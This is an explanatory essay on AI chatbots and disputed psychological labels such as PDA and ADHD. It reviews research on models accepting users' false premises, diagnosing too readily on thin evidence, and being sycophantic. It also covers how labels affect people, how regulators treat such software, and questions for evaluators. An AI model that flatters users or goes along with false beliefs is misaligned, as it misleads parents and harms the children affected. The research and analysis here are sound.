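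The label may not have changed the advice much. For HuffPost's *Can AI Solve Our Hardest Parenting Dilemmas?*, a journalist asked the same app, without using any label, about an imaginary toddler who had thrown her shoes across a subway station. The chatbot expressed sympathy, then suggested naming the child's feelings, offering her a choice or making a game of it. ChatGPT made much the same suggestions. A parent can check whether a label matters by comparing the answers to a question asked with and without it.

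Many people now ask chatbots about health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that about as many American adults turn to AI for health information as to social media, and that many do so because of cost and access to care. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that people's reasons include diagnosing themselves, and that nearly all users find the information helpful. These figures cover health in general, and a parent asking about a child's tantrums may not think of it as a health question.

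### False beliefs inside a teacher's question

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots correct a false belief that a user takes for granted. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek available in early 2025 on 20 neuromyths, or false beliefs about the brain and learning, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains.

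The researchers first asked each model directly whether each statement was correct. They then rewrote the statements as questions a teacher might ask. In the question about learning styles, the teacher wanted resource ideas for "my visual learners". In another, the teacher wanted to confirm dyslexia in some pupils by checking whether they saw letters backwards. Two raters put every version to every model seven times each, always in a new chat, and counted a reply as an error if it gave no hint that the belief was wrong.

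| How the false belief reached the model | Error rate, by model |
|---|---|
| As a statement to judge | 26–27% |
| Inside a teacher's question | 51–66% |
| Inside the question, with an instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

The models could usually identify the beliefs as false, but didn't do so when the teacher wanted something else. Asking for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only slightly. This may be because a model can find plenty of evidence about good diagrams without addressing whether visual learners exist. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) likewise found that models endorsed popular myths less than people did when researchers asked about them directly.

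The experiment couldn't measure the main risk of the instruction to correct assumptions, which is that a model might also object to true beliefs. Every teacher's question contained a false belief, because Richter and colleagues had also reversed a set of true statements to make them false, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The instruction looks easy to add, and a developer could build it into a product, but teachers have to suspect that they are wrong before they think of adding it themselves.

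It's also unclear how much these errors harm pupils. The review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* found no data showing that teachers who believe neuromyths teach worse, and cited a study in which award-winning teachers believed them about as often as other teachers.

A warning may not be enough in medicine, where the stakes are higher. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 online forum questions to which a doctor had replied by correcting the patient's premise before giving advice. In an example modelled on these, someone finds a small bump under their arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5 addressed a false assumption in 88% of its replies, but 73% still gave information that the doctors thought it should withhold, so at least 61% did both. Claude Opus 4.5 gave such information in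 60% of its replies.

Doctors read ten of the GPT-5 replies that included a correction and found that in three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. Richter and colleagues would have counted those replies as successes. Recognising the mistake was only part of the problem, because even when Sambara and colleagues gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, GPT-5 went along with them 60% of the time and Claude 33%.

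Disputed categories are harder still, because often nobody can say the premise is false. If a parent asks about PDA, a good reply might briefly mention that researchers disagree about the label, ask what the child does, and suggest things to try whether or not the label is right. Neither study tested for that kind of reply.

### Diagnosing when the evidence is ambiguous

Some users describe symptoms and want a label, and early tests suggested that models give diagnoses too readily. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, in *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Large Language Models Improves Performance*, gave models written psychiatric cases. GPT-4o found 77.6% of the correct diagnoses, but only 43.3% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. Adding decision trees written by experts raised the second figure to 65.3%. *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large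 Language Models* is a later study of 106 cases, in which a newer model that checked its own answers reached about 78% on both measures.

Real cases are often less clear, and *MENTALBENCH* (2026) deliberately includes ambiguous ones. A psychiatrist helped turn the DSM's rules for 23 disorders into a network of symptoms, time limits and exclusions. The researchers then used language models to write 24,750 imaginary cases from it. Two diagnoses fit each ambiguous case because the detail that would separate them is missing. The clear cases include that detail, so only one diagnosis fits. The models being tested could choose one or more of four options, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

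| Model | Ambiguous cases correct | Clear cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 235B (open) | 54% | 29% |

The commercial models tended to give only one diagnosis even when two fitted. The open models more often erred the other way, keeping a diagnosis that the evidence ruled out. All the models did well on the clear cases when the prompt limited them to one answer. They could apply the criteria but were poor at determining how many diagnoses the evidence allowed. A user who asks "is it ADHD or anxiety?" already suggests that the answer is one of the two.

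*MENTALBENCH* treats the DSM's boundaries as correct, so it measures only how well a model applies the manual.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on real notes about 1,048 patients at a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements. Even when the prompt allowed the models to decline, most of them diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that lacked enough information. Only about 9% of the notes lacked enough information, so the exact rates are uncertain. One model was much more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

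The researchers also showed the models each note one section at a time. Without an instruction to ask for more information, GPT-5.4 asked for it at the first stage in only about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists would have waited to diagnose. Diagnoses that came too early were less accurate. Someone who describes themselves to a chatbot in three sentences usually gives it less information than the opening section of a hospital note would.

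The way a consultation opens can also affect what a model asks next. *CLIMB* (2026) simulated general medicine consultations with patients who had more than one illness. Each consultation opened with a complaint caused by one of those illnesses, and at that point the evidence favoured that illness over an equally severe second one by 8 percentage points. The questions the model chose had increased this gap to 16 points by the time it stopped asking, though the margin of error was wide. A user's label might steer the questions in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

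### Hacking's looping effect

Chatbots often accept labels that they should question. How much this matters depends on what labels do to people. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that classifying people differs from classifying things because people can react to the classification. A quark behaves the same whatever physicists call it, but a person who learns that she has a disorder may start to see herself and act differently. The category may then have to change to fit these changes in her. Hacking called this a looping effect.

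In his 2006 essay *Making Up People*, Hacking used multiple personality as an example:

1. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, a condition that their profession had largely forgotten.
2. The diagnosis was sensational, and patients and therapists learned what it was supposed to look like.
3. More unhappy people began to show the expected symptoms.
4. The symptoms became more extreme. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17.
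5. Experts added the new behaviour to their description of the disorder, and therapists began trying to draw out more personalities.

The account is plausible, but it is historical and has no control group. Psychiatrists might also have found more cases because they were looking for them. Looping also doesn't show that a condition is unreal. Hacking thought that autism could have a biological cause and still change as people learned about it. His argument is more useful as a set of claims to test, and researchers have tested some of them separately, especially whether labels change expectations and how people see themselves.

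### Teachers' expectations

The best-known experiment is Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They gave an IQ test to pupils at a Californian primary school, picked about one child in five at random, and told the teachers that the test had identified these children as about to "bloom". Eight months later the "bloomers" had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the other children 8.4.

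Most of the difference came from the two youngest year groups. In first grade it was 15.4 points, but that figure is based on only seven bloomers. From third grade up, there was little difference. Critics also pointed out that the test gave some of the youngest children implausible scores.

Jussim and Harber reassessed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005). They concluded that teachers' expectations can be self-fulfilling, but that the effect is usually small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a standardised scale, and more likely to fade than to build up. Expectations predict pupils' results mostly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. The effects may be much larger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

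Timing seems to matter as well. In his 1984 analysis of 18 experiments, Stephen Raudenbush found almost no effect on IQ when teachers had known the pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the false information. Software that flags children in the first week of term could therefore have more influence than software that reports in March.

Rosenthal and Jacobson's label was flattering. Researchers can't ethically tell teachers that randomly chosen children are slow, so there is less direct evidence about damaging labels in real classrooms. Experiments with imaginary pupils, like the one on learning styles, avoid the ethical problem but measure only opinions.

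### Assigning a diagnosis at random

Ohan, Visser and colleagues (2011) asked 34 teachers and 32 education students in Canada to read descriptions of children who met the criteria for ADHD. Only some of the descriptions included the label. The label made readers think the child was more impaired, gave them more negative feelings and made them less confident. It also made them more willing to carry out a treatment plan.

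Mild problems are probably closer to what many people discuss with chatbots. Altmann, Fleischmann and colleagues (2024) studied these in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*. In their experiments, adding a diagnosis to a borderline case made people more sympathetic and more supportive of treatment and of allowances at work or school. It also made them more pessimistic about recovery.

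A label can also change what people report about themselves. Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) gave people a sham saliva test and told a randomly chosen group that they had a genetic predisposition to depression. That group remembered more symptoms of depression from the previous two weeks than people who got the opposite result, although random assignment should have made the two groups' actual symptoms similar. A predisposition isn't a diagnosis, but the finding casts some doubt on using symptom questionnaires as a reference standard.

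Long-term evidence is harder to interpret because researchers cannot randomly assign children a diagnosis that lasts for years. Kazda and colleagues (2022) compared 393 Australian adolescents who had an ADHD diagnosis with 393 who had similar levels of inattentive and hyperactive behaviour but no diagnosis. The two groups reported a similar overall quality of life. Those with a diagnosis felt a weaker sense of belonging at school, and their odds of harming themselves were about 2.5 times as high. The diagnosis may have contributed, but clinicians may also have been more likely to diagnose children with difficulties that the matching missed.

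### Relief, self-understanding and access to help

Young people describe both good and bad effects. O'Connor, Kadianaki and colleagues (2018) reviewed 38 interview studies in *How does psychiatric diagnosis affect young people's self-concept and social identity?* Some young people felt that a diagnosis devalued them or set them apart. Others said that it explained things they had blamed themselves for, showed other people that their difficulties were real, or helped them find people like themselves. One person could have several of these reactions at once. The interviews don't show how common each reaction is, but they make it hard to argue that labels are only harmful or only helpful.

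People without a diagnosis can still be given other labels. A child with undiagnosed ADHD may be called lazy for years, and a child with undiagnosed autism may be called rude. Oredipe and colleagues (2023) surveyed 78 autistic university students and found that those who learned they were autistic at a younger age reported better wellbeing as adults. Knowing early may have helped them, or families who tell a child early may also be more supportive in other ways.

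An accurate label can improve how other people react. Sasson and Morrison (2019) found that non-autistic people watching short recordings of autistic adults formed more favourable first impressions when told that the adults were autistic. Viewers who might otherwise have thought someone cold or odd had a better explanation. This benefit depends on the label being right and on viewers knowing something about autism.

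The community around a label can help too. A survey by Cooper, Smith and Russell (2017) found that autistic adults who identify more strongly with other autistic people tend to have higher self-esteem. The mothers who valued a shared understanding of PDA described something similar, so a community can form around a label before researchers agree on whether the label is valid.

The most practical benefit of an established diagnosis is treatment. A Swedish study by Li and colleagues (2024) followed 148,578 people with ADHD, none of whom could have got medication without a diagnosis. Over two years, about 39 in every 10,000 of those who started medication died, compared with 48 in every 10,000 of those who didn't. The study wasn't a randomised trial, although the researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups.

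### Whether awareness inflates reported problems

In a 2023 paper, *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?*, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews suggested that mental health awareness campaigns may be partly responsible for the rise in reported problems. They called this the "prevalence inflation hypothesis" and described two ways it could happen. Some people recognise a real problem that they would once have missed, which is what campaigners want. Others start to interpret ordinary distress as a disorder.

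The second route could become a loop like the one Hacking described. A teenager who decides that her nerves before parties are an anxiety disorder may start avoiding parties. Avoidance usually makes anxiety worse, so her problem may become more like the disorder she thought she had. Surveys then record more anxiety, which prompts more campaigns. Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis and called for research to test it.

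In one test, Dasha Sandra and colleagues at the University of Toronto randomly assigned about 200 young adults without ADHD to different workshops. Those who attended one about ADHD became more likely to think that they had it, and the effect lasted at least a week. Adding a lesson on how expectations can produce symptoms reduced the effect. This supports the first part of the hypothesis, that information can lead people to label themselves wrongly. It doesn't show that people then get worse, or that awareness explains much of the rise in national surveys.

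A chatbot could work like such a workshop for one person. Someone who asks whether poor concentration is a sign of ADHD will probably get a list of other signs and may recognise several. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, warn of a "one-person echo chamber", in which users' own beliefs come back to them looking like outside confirmation. Their experiment measured whether GPT-4o associated symptoms with men or women, so it didn't test this effect.

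### When the label comes from a machine

Most of the evidence so far concerns labels that people gave to other people. The few experiments on labels from machines mostly involve temporary states such as stress or tiredness.

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) measured the electrical activity of 64 people's skin and showed them the readings. The researchers described a high reading to some people as "stress" and to others as "alertness and engagement". People's judgments of their own feelings shifted strongly towards the description they saw, and some overrode their own impressions because they thought the system had better access to their emotions.

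In another experiment, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) had 63 people with insomnia wear a sleep-tracking watch, then gave them false feedback about how they had slept. People told they had slept badly reported lower mood and more sleepiness during the day than people told they had slept well. As with Lebowitz and Ahn's saliva test, the feedback changed the symptoms people reported even though it wasn't based on any relevant measurement.

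Chatbots can influence users' beliefs by agreeing with them as well as by measuring them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues) found that 11 leading models were nearly 50% more sycophantic than people when giving advice about personal conflicts. In the experiments, agreeable replies left users more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A chatbot that replies "yes, that sounds like ADHD" might plausibly make users more certain too, but findings about personal conflicts may not apply to diagnoses.

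Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same tentative label from a chatbot, a questionnaire or a clinician, and following them for several months. A clinician's label might affect people more because they trust the source. But a chatbot is always available, so someone can discuss the label with it every night.

A chatbot's label could bring some of the benefits of a diagnosis, such as relief or contact with a community, but it can't authorise a prescription or extra time in an exam. A person could therefore get the pessimism that comes with a diagnosis without the practical help. The label might still be useful if it persuades them to see a clinician, particularly if they belong to a group that clinicians tend to overlook.

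### From an output to new training data

An automated label could become harder to correct as it passes through four stages. Software produces the label, somebody believes it, it enters a record, and a company trains new software on that record. There is evidence for parts of this process, but nobody has followed a psychological label through all four stages.

The step from output to belief has the most support, including the experiments on stress and sleep and evidence that software can mislead professionals. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Clinicians can check software's predictions about lung and heart problems against an X-ray, but there may be no comparable way to check a psychological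 label.

A parent's belief can enter a record when they tell a doctor, answer a questionnaire or ask a school for support. In the questionnaire study of demand avoidance, unconfirmed beliefs became data, since most of the parents reported PDA without a clinical diagnosis. It isn't known how many parents first got the idea from software.

Once something is in a medical record, it tends to stay there. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) analysed 23,630 hospital notes and found that clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported the rest. What is in the record can also affect the next reader. Goddu and colleagues (2018) gave each of 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same imaginary patient. Those who read the note with stigmatising language had more negative attitudes towards the patient and chose less aggressive treatment for the pain.

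The last step, from records to training data, is common practice. Companies train diagnostic software on clinicians' past decisions and language models on public text, which now includes people's accounts of what chatbots told them. Adam and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when a hospital model influences the records later used to retrain it. False alarms increased with each round because the new data recorded some of the model's earlier mistakes as correct answers.

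An invented example shows how this could also make software look better than it is. Suppose clinicians working alone would diagnose a condition in 100 of 1,000 children. The software flags 90 of those 100 and 90 other children, so half of its flags are right. If clinicians see the flags and accept one in five of the wrong ones, they diagnose 118 children instead of 100, and 108 of the 180 flags match a diagnosis. The share of flags counted as right rises from 50% to 60%, although the software hasn't changed.

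A hospital could prevent this by hiding the software's result from clinicians for a randomly chosen share of the children, and testing and retraining the software only on those children's diagnoses. Families' beliefs would be harder to keep out of the diagnoses, since many parents will have asked a chatbot before the appointment.

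## How evaluators can judge a product whose category is disputed

A school considering software to sort pupils, or a charity asked to fund a parenting app, usually has to decide long before researchers agree about the category. Regulators and health assessors face the same problem. Their rules mostly concern safety, accuracy and advertised benefits, and rarely require a company to show that its category is sound.

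### The FDA's line between wellness and medicine

In the United States, whether the FDA reviews health software depends largely on what the company says it is for. Software for diagnosing or treating a disease or condition is generally a medical device, but since 2016 the law has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency distinguishes between the two.

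The FDA treats claims that a computer game will diagnose or treat autism, or help treat an anxiety disorder, as medical claims. It treats claims to improve concentration, "instruction following" or learning capacity as general wellness claims, along with claims to improve the flow of qi, the "energy" of traditional Chinese medicine. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products sold with general wellness claims, but it warns that coverage by this policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

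A company can therefore attract more scrutiny by naming an established condition than by naming something nobody has shown to exist. That is defensible for an agency concerned with medical harm, since a wrong autism result could delay a child's care. But a buyer can't treat the lack of FDA objections as evidence that a category is valid. A demand avoidance app could probably remain a wellness product if its maker promised better "instruction following", while a promise to treat PDA might make it a device. The guidance has no rule for conditions that appear in no diagnostic manual.

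A company may mention a disease in a wellness claim if experts generally accept that a healthy habit helps with that disease. For example, it can say that an app for tracking sleep, work and exercise may help people live well with anxiety. This requirement is the closest the policy comes to a scientific test, but it covers the link between the habit and the disease and assumes that the disease is a valid category.

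The policy covers only low-risk products, and the risks it describes are physical. Its examples of products that are too risky include sunlamps, implants, lasers and electrical brain stimulation. None of these examples is a product whose main danger is giving someone the wrong label.

### Evidence for claimed benefits

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what works. Its evidence standards for digital health tools, first published in 2018 and revised in 2022 to cover AI better, require more evidence for products that diagnose, treat or guide care than for those that only give information. A company has to describe its product's intended users, compare the product with existing care and provide evidence for the benefits it claims.

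NICE also expects products to give reliable health information and to be credible with British professionals. These requirements come closer to testing the category, but professionals can find a category credible without good evidence for it, as many teachers do with learning styles. A company could also run a good trial on users it defines as "children with a PDA profile" without showing that the profile differs from anxiety or ADHD. NICE would then know whether the product helped those children, which is arguably what a health service most needs to know.

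Consumer regulators can act against false or unsupported advertising whether or not a product is medical. In January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Lumos Labs, the maker of the Lumosity brain-training games. The commission alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its advertised claims that the games improved performance at work and school and delayed memory loss in old age. Lumos Labs agreed to pay $2 million and to make such claims in future only if human trials supported them.

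People who practise a game usually get better at it, and a company can easily measure that. The commission wanted evidence that the improvement carried over to ordinary life. The same principle would require the maker of a demand avoidance app to show that children cope better at home, even if its software recognised the label well. But the commission acted years after Lumosity went on sale, and it needed specific promises to test. An app that promises only to "support PDA families" gives a consumer regulator much less to test, but it still presents PDA as a fact.

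### European duties for school software

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion inference in schools and imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these are systems used to decide admissions, evaluate what pupils have learned, choose the level of education a pupil will get, or detect cheating in tests. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), these uses count as high-risk only in, or in the context of, an educational institution, so a parenting app for home use would presumably fall outside them.

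The draft also classes evaluation as high-risk when it contributes to a final grade or qualification, but not when it is ongoing feedback that only helps a pupil learn. This matters for teaching software because a wrong category could shape a pupil's lessons for years without directly affecting a grade.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classifies software by the decision at stake, regardless of how well supported the psychological category is. In one example, software that classifies pupils with special educational needs and recommends placements is high-risk. It might draw on IQ tests, behavioural assessments and psychologists' reports on a pupil's "learning styles". In another, a "neurodiverse learning companion" that adapts lessons to the needs and learning styles of pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD is not high-risk, provided it is not intended to grade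 or assess them. The Commission mentions learning styles in both examples without comment, although research has not supported matching lessons to them.

High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One of the data requirements relates to the disputed category. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers' practices must cover their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent".

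A company that trained software on schools' past decisions about learning disabilities would therefore have to address its assumption that those decisions identified the right children. An auditor could use this requirement to ask for evidence, but the article doesn't specify how good the evidence must be. Developers must also examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as can happen when software-generated labels are used in new training data. If a developer doesn't train a model, the data requirements apply only to the data used for testing.

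These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. A school that buys software before December 2027 will have to ask these questions itself.

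### Products that fall between the rules

The table applies the American and European rules to five kinds of product. Its answers are inferences from the text of the rules, because regulators decide each case on its details.

| Product | FDA review as a medical device | EU high-risk duties for education |
|---|---|---|
| Autism diagnostic aid for clinics | Yes | No, but medical device rules apply |
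| Software that recommends special education placements | Generally no | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Tutor that adapts to learning styles | No | Only if it also affects grades or placement |
| Demand avoidance app for use at home | Probably not, unless sold to diagnose or treat | No |
| Cry translator | Probably not | No |

The last three products need little or no official approval, yet they include some of the most weakly supported categories. Even for the first two, an evaluator can check every requirement without questioning whether the category is valid. When the FDA reviewed autism devices, for example, it relied on their agreement with specialists' diagnoses. That was reasonable for autism, but the same method would work badly if specialists had no good evidence for the category.

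Regulation can also depend too much on a product's technology. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed formula for identifying learning disabilities, like the one in X-BASS, might therefore be exempt from duties that would apply to a machine-learning system making the same recommendation, even though the effect on a child would be the same.

### Treating the software as a measurement

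Psychologists and test developers have methods for examining the category itself. *Interdisciplinary research* (Mussgnug, 2026) describes an influential 2021 paper in which the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied some of these methods to AI. They argued that developers often confuse a construct with the data that stand in for it. For example, a health system might want to know which patients need the most care but train its software to predict which will cost the most. Insurance affects costs, so the software could underestimate the needs of poorly insured people.

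Jacobs and Wallach recommend treating such software as a measurement. Developers should write down how they think the construct produces the data, then test those assumptions. The tests include checking convergent and discriminant validity, whether the measure covers the whole construct, whether it predicts what it should, and what happens when people use it.

Michael Kane, an American testing expert, developed a way to organise the evidence. Kane's method begins with a written argument that leads from a person's performance to the decision somebody will make about them, and then tests each step. For software that detects depression in a voice, the argument might have four steps:

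1. The software scores the recording correctly.
2. The person would get a similar score from another recording on another day.
3. The score reflects depression, and not just tiredness or a cold.
4. A nurse who phones everyone with a high score will do more good than harm.

A study of how closely the software's results match a questionnaire's provides some evidence for the third step and very little for the fourth. The argument fails if any step is unsupported, so better evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

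Kane's method is fair to developers, because a modest claim needs less evidence than an ambitious one. But a company can write a modest argument for an evaluator and put a much bigger claim on its website, so the evaluator should test the claim that users see. The FDA similarly expects advertising for a wellness product to stay within the product's stated purpose.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, lists five sources of evidence about what a score means: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the parts of the test fit together, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test. As an example of a content problem, Alaa and colleagues cite a 1982 study of the Beck Depression Inventory. It found that the inventory fully covered six of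 the nine criteria for depression in the DSM of the time, only partly covered sleep and eating, and left out agitation.

Evaluators can easily overlook evidence about how people arrive at their answers. Researchers tested how the parts of the new demand avoidance questionnaire fit together and how it related to other measures. An evaluator might also want to sit with parents as they fill it in. If one parent counts a request to turn off a game as an ordinary demand and another doesn't, their children's scores mean different things.

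The *Standards* require anyone who uses a test for a new purpose to justify that use. A school that used a reading screener to assign children to special education, for example, couldn't rely on the developer's evidence that the test works for screening.

### Whether consequences count

The psychologist Samuel Messick brought the separate types of validity together under construct validity and insisted that evaluators examine a test's consequences. He thought a bad consequence counted against a test's validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct or picking up something irrelevant to it. Suppose a dyslexia screener misses struggling readers who are learning in a second language. If that happens because the software has learned to attribute their errors to the second language, the harm is evidence against the validity of its scores.

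Other testing experts, including James Popham, replied that consequences matter but belong to a separate judgement about policy, and worried that including them would blur the meaning of validity. Popham had a point, since calling a perfectly accurate but intrusive emotion detector "invalid" would misdescribe the problem. For a funder, the disagreement is mostly about terminology, because either kind of harm is a reason not to pay for a product.

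Mussgnug has the more practical worry that developers of educational AI have often adopted only the parts of validation that they can turn into a statistical test, and ignored questions such as what "learning" means in a particular classroom. The tests then make a product look legitimate even though they don't cover its central idea. Mussgnug suggests that developers of such software should be held to the norms of education or medicine from the start, instead of treating AI as a separate field that borrows a few of their methods. For a school, this would mean giving an educational psychologist a real say in what it buys.

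### Why developers carry on with an invalid target

Even when a category is well established, the data may not capture it. *Burying the Lead*, a 2025 study by Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, examined ten articles about AI tools that use the text of patients' records to support clinical decisions. The researchers worked out from each article's goal what the software should predict and who should supply the labels, then compared this with what it actually predicted. The two did not match in three of the ten articles.

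One of the three tools was meant to find depression that doctors had missed in cancer patients. Its training labels came from recorded diagnoses, so it learned from data that labelled those missed cases "no depression". Another tool was meant to choose the best treatment for back pain, but it predicted which treatment patients had been referred for and had no data on whether they got better. The third was meant to sort referrals by a hospital's official criteria, but it learned from older decisions that did not always follow them.

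The developers of all three tools discussed these problems in their articles. They continued because better data would have taken too much time or money, and because they could still achieve other goals, such as saving clinicians' time or publishing a new technique. The short descriptions of the tools left out or obscured the limitation. For instance, the back pain article described its models as suggesting "optimal treatments".

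Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge that ten articles are too few to show how common this is. But evaluators can copy their method in an afternoon by writing down the ideal training label before looking at the actual one. They may be unable to do this for a disputed category. Nobody can specify the ideal label for PDA, for example, because there is no accepted standard for who has it, and a developer can't solve that by collecting more data.

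Kernahan and colleagues recommend that developers define success before they start and decide what result would make them stop. Funders are in a good position to insist on this, because they can withhold the next payment.

### Wait, permit or do without the category

One response to a disputed category is to keep it out of products until researchers validate it. The best argument for waiting is that labels are easier to introduce than to remove. Once software has put a label in thousands of school records, teachers and parents start to rely on it, companies train new models on it, and researchers find it harder to recruit people who have never heard of it. Waiting also puts the burden of proof on the company that expects to profit.

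Evaluators can't simply require products to use validated categories, because there is no agreed standard for when a category counts as validated. Most psychiatric diagnoses would fail Kendell and Jablensky's strict standard, and a rule that kept depression out of software would be hard to defend. A better definition could also take ten years, and a parent whose child hasn't been to school for a month needs help now.

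Others would allow a disputed category where it proves useful, as Kendell and Jablensky did for diagnoses. A randomised trial can test whether a product helps without settling whether its category is valid. If parents who use a PDA app have calmer children than parents who use a similar app that leaves out the category, the PDA app does some good, even if PDA later turns out to be a form of anxiety.

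Most trials test a whole package, which makes it hard to tell which part helped. The autistic children who wore emotion-reading glasses improved, but they also played extra games with a parent. Similarly, sensible advice that comes with a useless label could make the label look useful. A twelve-week trial would also miss harms that build up slowly, such as a teacher expecting less of a child for years.

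A developer can also build a product around behaviour and need instead of the disputed category. Understood's Parent Coach starts from an argument over a screen, and thymia's system estimates separate symptoms, though it also gives an overall depression score. Such software can remain usable when the diagnostic manuals change. It can also help a child who falls just short of a diagnosis, which fits the English review's proposal that support should depend on need.

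This approach is less neutral than it sounds. An adult who records that a child "refused lunch" has already interpreted what happened, as critics of the PDA label would point out. Similar behaviour can also have different causes that need different responses, which is why clinicians group cases. And a list of behaviours can't provide the community or access to help that some labels bring.

Building around behaviour seems the best default for software that gives everyday advice, because the advice can usually be tested without the label. The case for using a label is stronger when a recognised diagnosis controls access to help, as with autism in much of the United States. Waiting makes most sense when the software itself would assign an untested label and pass it to people with power over the child.

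### Six questions for an evaluator

The following questions combine the frameworks above with the research on how labels affect people. No regulator has adopted them as a test. They are ordered roughly from least to most work to answer, so an evaluator can sometimes stop early.

1. What does the company claim about the category? The evaluator should collect the claims that users see, including the app's own messages, and compare them with the small print. "Advice for parents who use the term PDA" needs much less support than "find out if your child has PDA".
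2. What is the category's standing? Reviews by researchers who neither invented the category nor sell anything based on it are the best place to find out whether anyone has tested it and what they found.
3. Were the labels independent of the people promoting the category? Families who come from a support group for the condition usually accept the label already, so their answers can't show that it picks out a distinct set of children.
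4. Would the product help as much without the label? The company should compare its product with a version that gives the same advice and omits the category. If the two work equally well, it can drop the label and avoid most of the remaining problems.
5. What happens to someone wrongly labelled? An unnecessary reading lesson costs a child half an hour, while a missed illness can cost far more. The evaluator should follow an imaginary wrong result through the home, the school and the clinic.
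6. How can the label be corrected or removed? Deleting it from an app doesn't delete it from a report that a parent has emailed to a school, or from a model that the company has already trained.

A good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another, but the stakes affect how good the answers need to be. A free app that suggests ways to get a toddler into a coat needs less evidence than a special education classifier.

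### An invented funding proposal

Suppose a start-up asks a children's charity for £300,000 to develop Sidestep, an AI coach for parents of "demand-avoidant" children aged 5 to 11. Parents answer 12 questions, and if the score is high enough, the app displays "Your child has a PDA profile". A language model then helps the parents reword requests and decide which demands to drop. The company also plans to send schools a weekly report and to use parents' conversations to improve the questionnaire.

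The start-up reports that its questionnaire agreed with parents' own views in 91% of 400 families it recruited through a PDA support group, and that 84% of parents in a small pilot found the coach helpful.

The company's terms of use state that Sidestep is not a diagnostic tool, but few parents would read "Your child has a PDA profile" that way. Researchers have barely tested PDA as a category. A neutral sentence such as "some people call this pattern PDA, but researchers disagree about it" would match the evidence better.

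The 91% figure is not evidence for the label. All 400 families already believed that their child had PDA, so a questionnaire that gave every child a high score would have matched 100% of their beliefs. The pilot result is a little more useful because it suggests that parents like the coach, but it doesn't show whether they liked the advice, the label or being able to write to it at seven in the morning.

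As a quick check, the company could send the coach 50 real questions from parents, once with PDA in its instructions and once without, and ask clinicians to compare the replies. If the replies were much the same, the label would be adding little to the advice. It could still affect how parents see their child, which only a trial could measure.

A wrong label could harm the child. The coach might treat stomach pain as an excuse or reinforce an anxious child's avoidance of school. Deleting the app would not remove the mistake from weekly reports already sent to teachers, or parents' guesses from the training data the company plans to collect from conversations.

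These problems are fixable, and exhausted parents could well benefit from a good coach. The charity might reasonably offer the money in stages, on these conditions:

- The company removes the questionnaire and the school report.
- The coach asks what happened before suggesting a cause. It checks for pain, illness, tiredness and sensory problems, and tells parents when to see a doctor.
- If a parent mentions PDA, the coach briefly explains the disagreement and still helps.
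- Parents can see, correct and delete whatever the coach has stored about their child, and the company doesn't use their labels for training.
- Researchers with no financial interest in the company or in PDA run a trial, register their plan in advance and publish the result whatever it is.
- The charity and the company agree before the trial on what result would end the funding.

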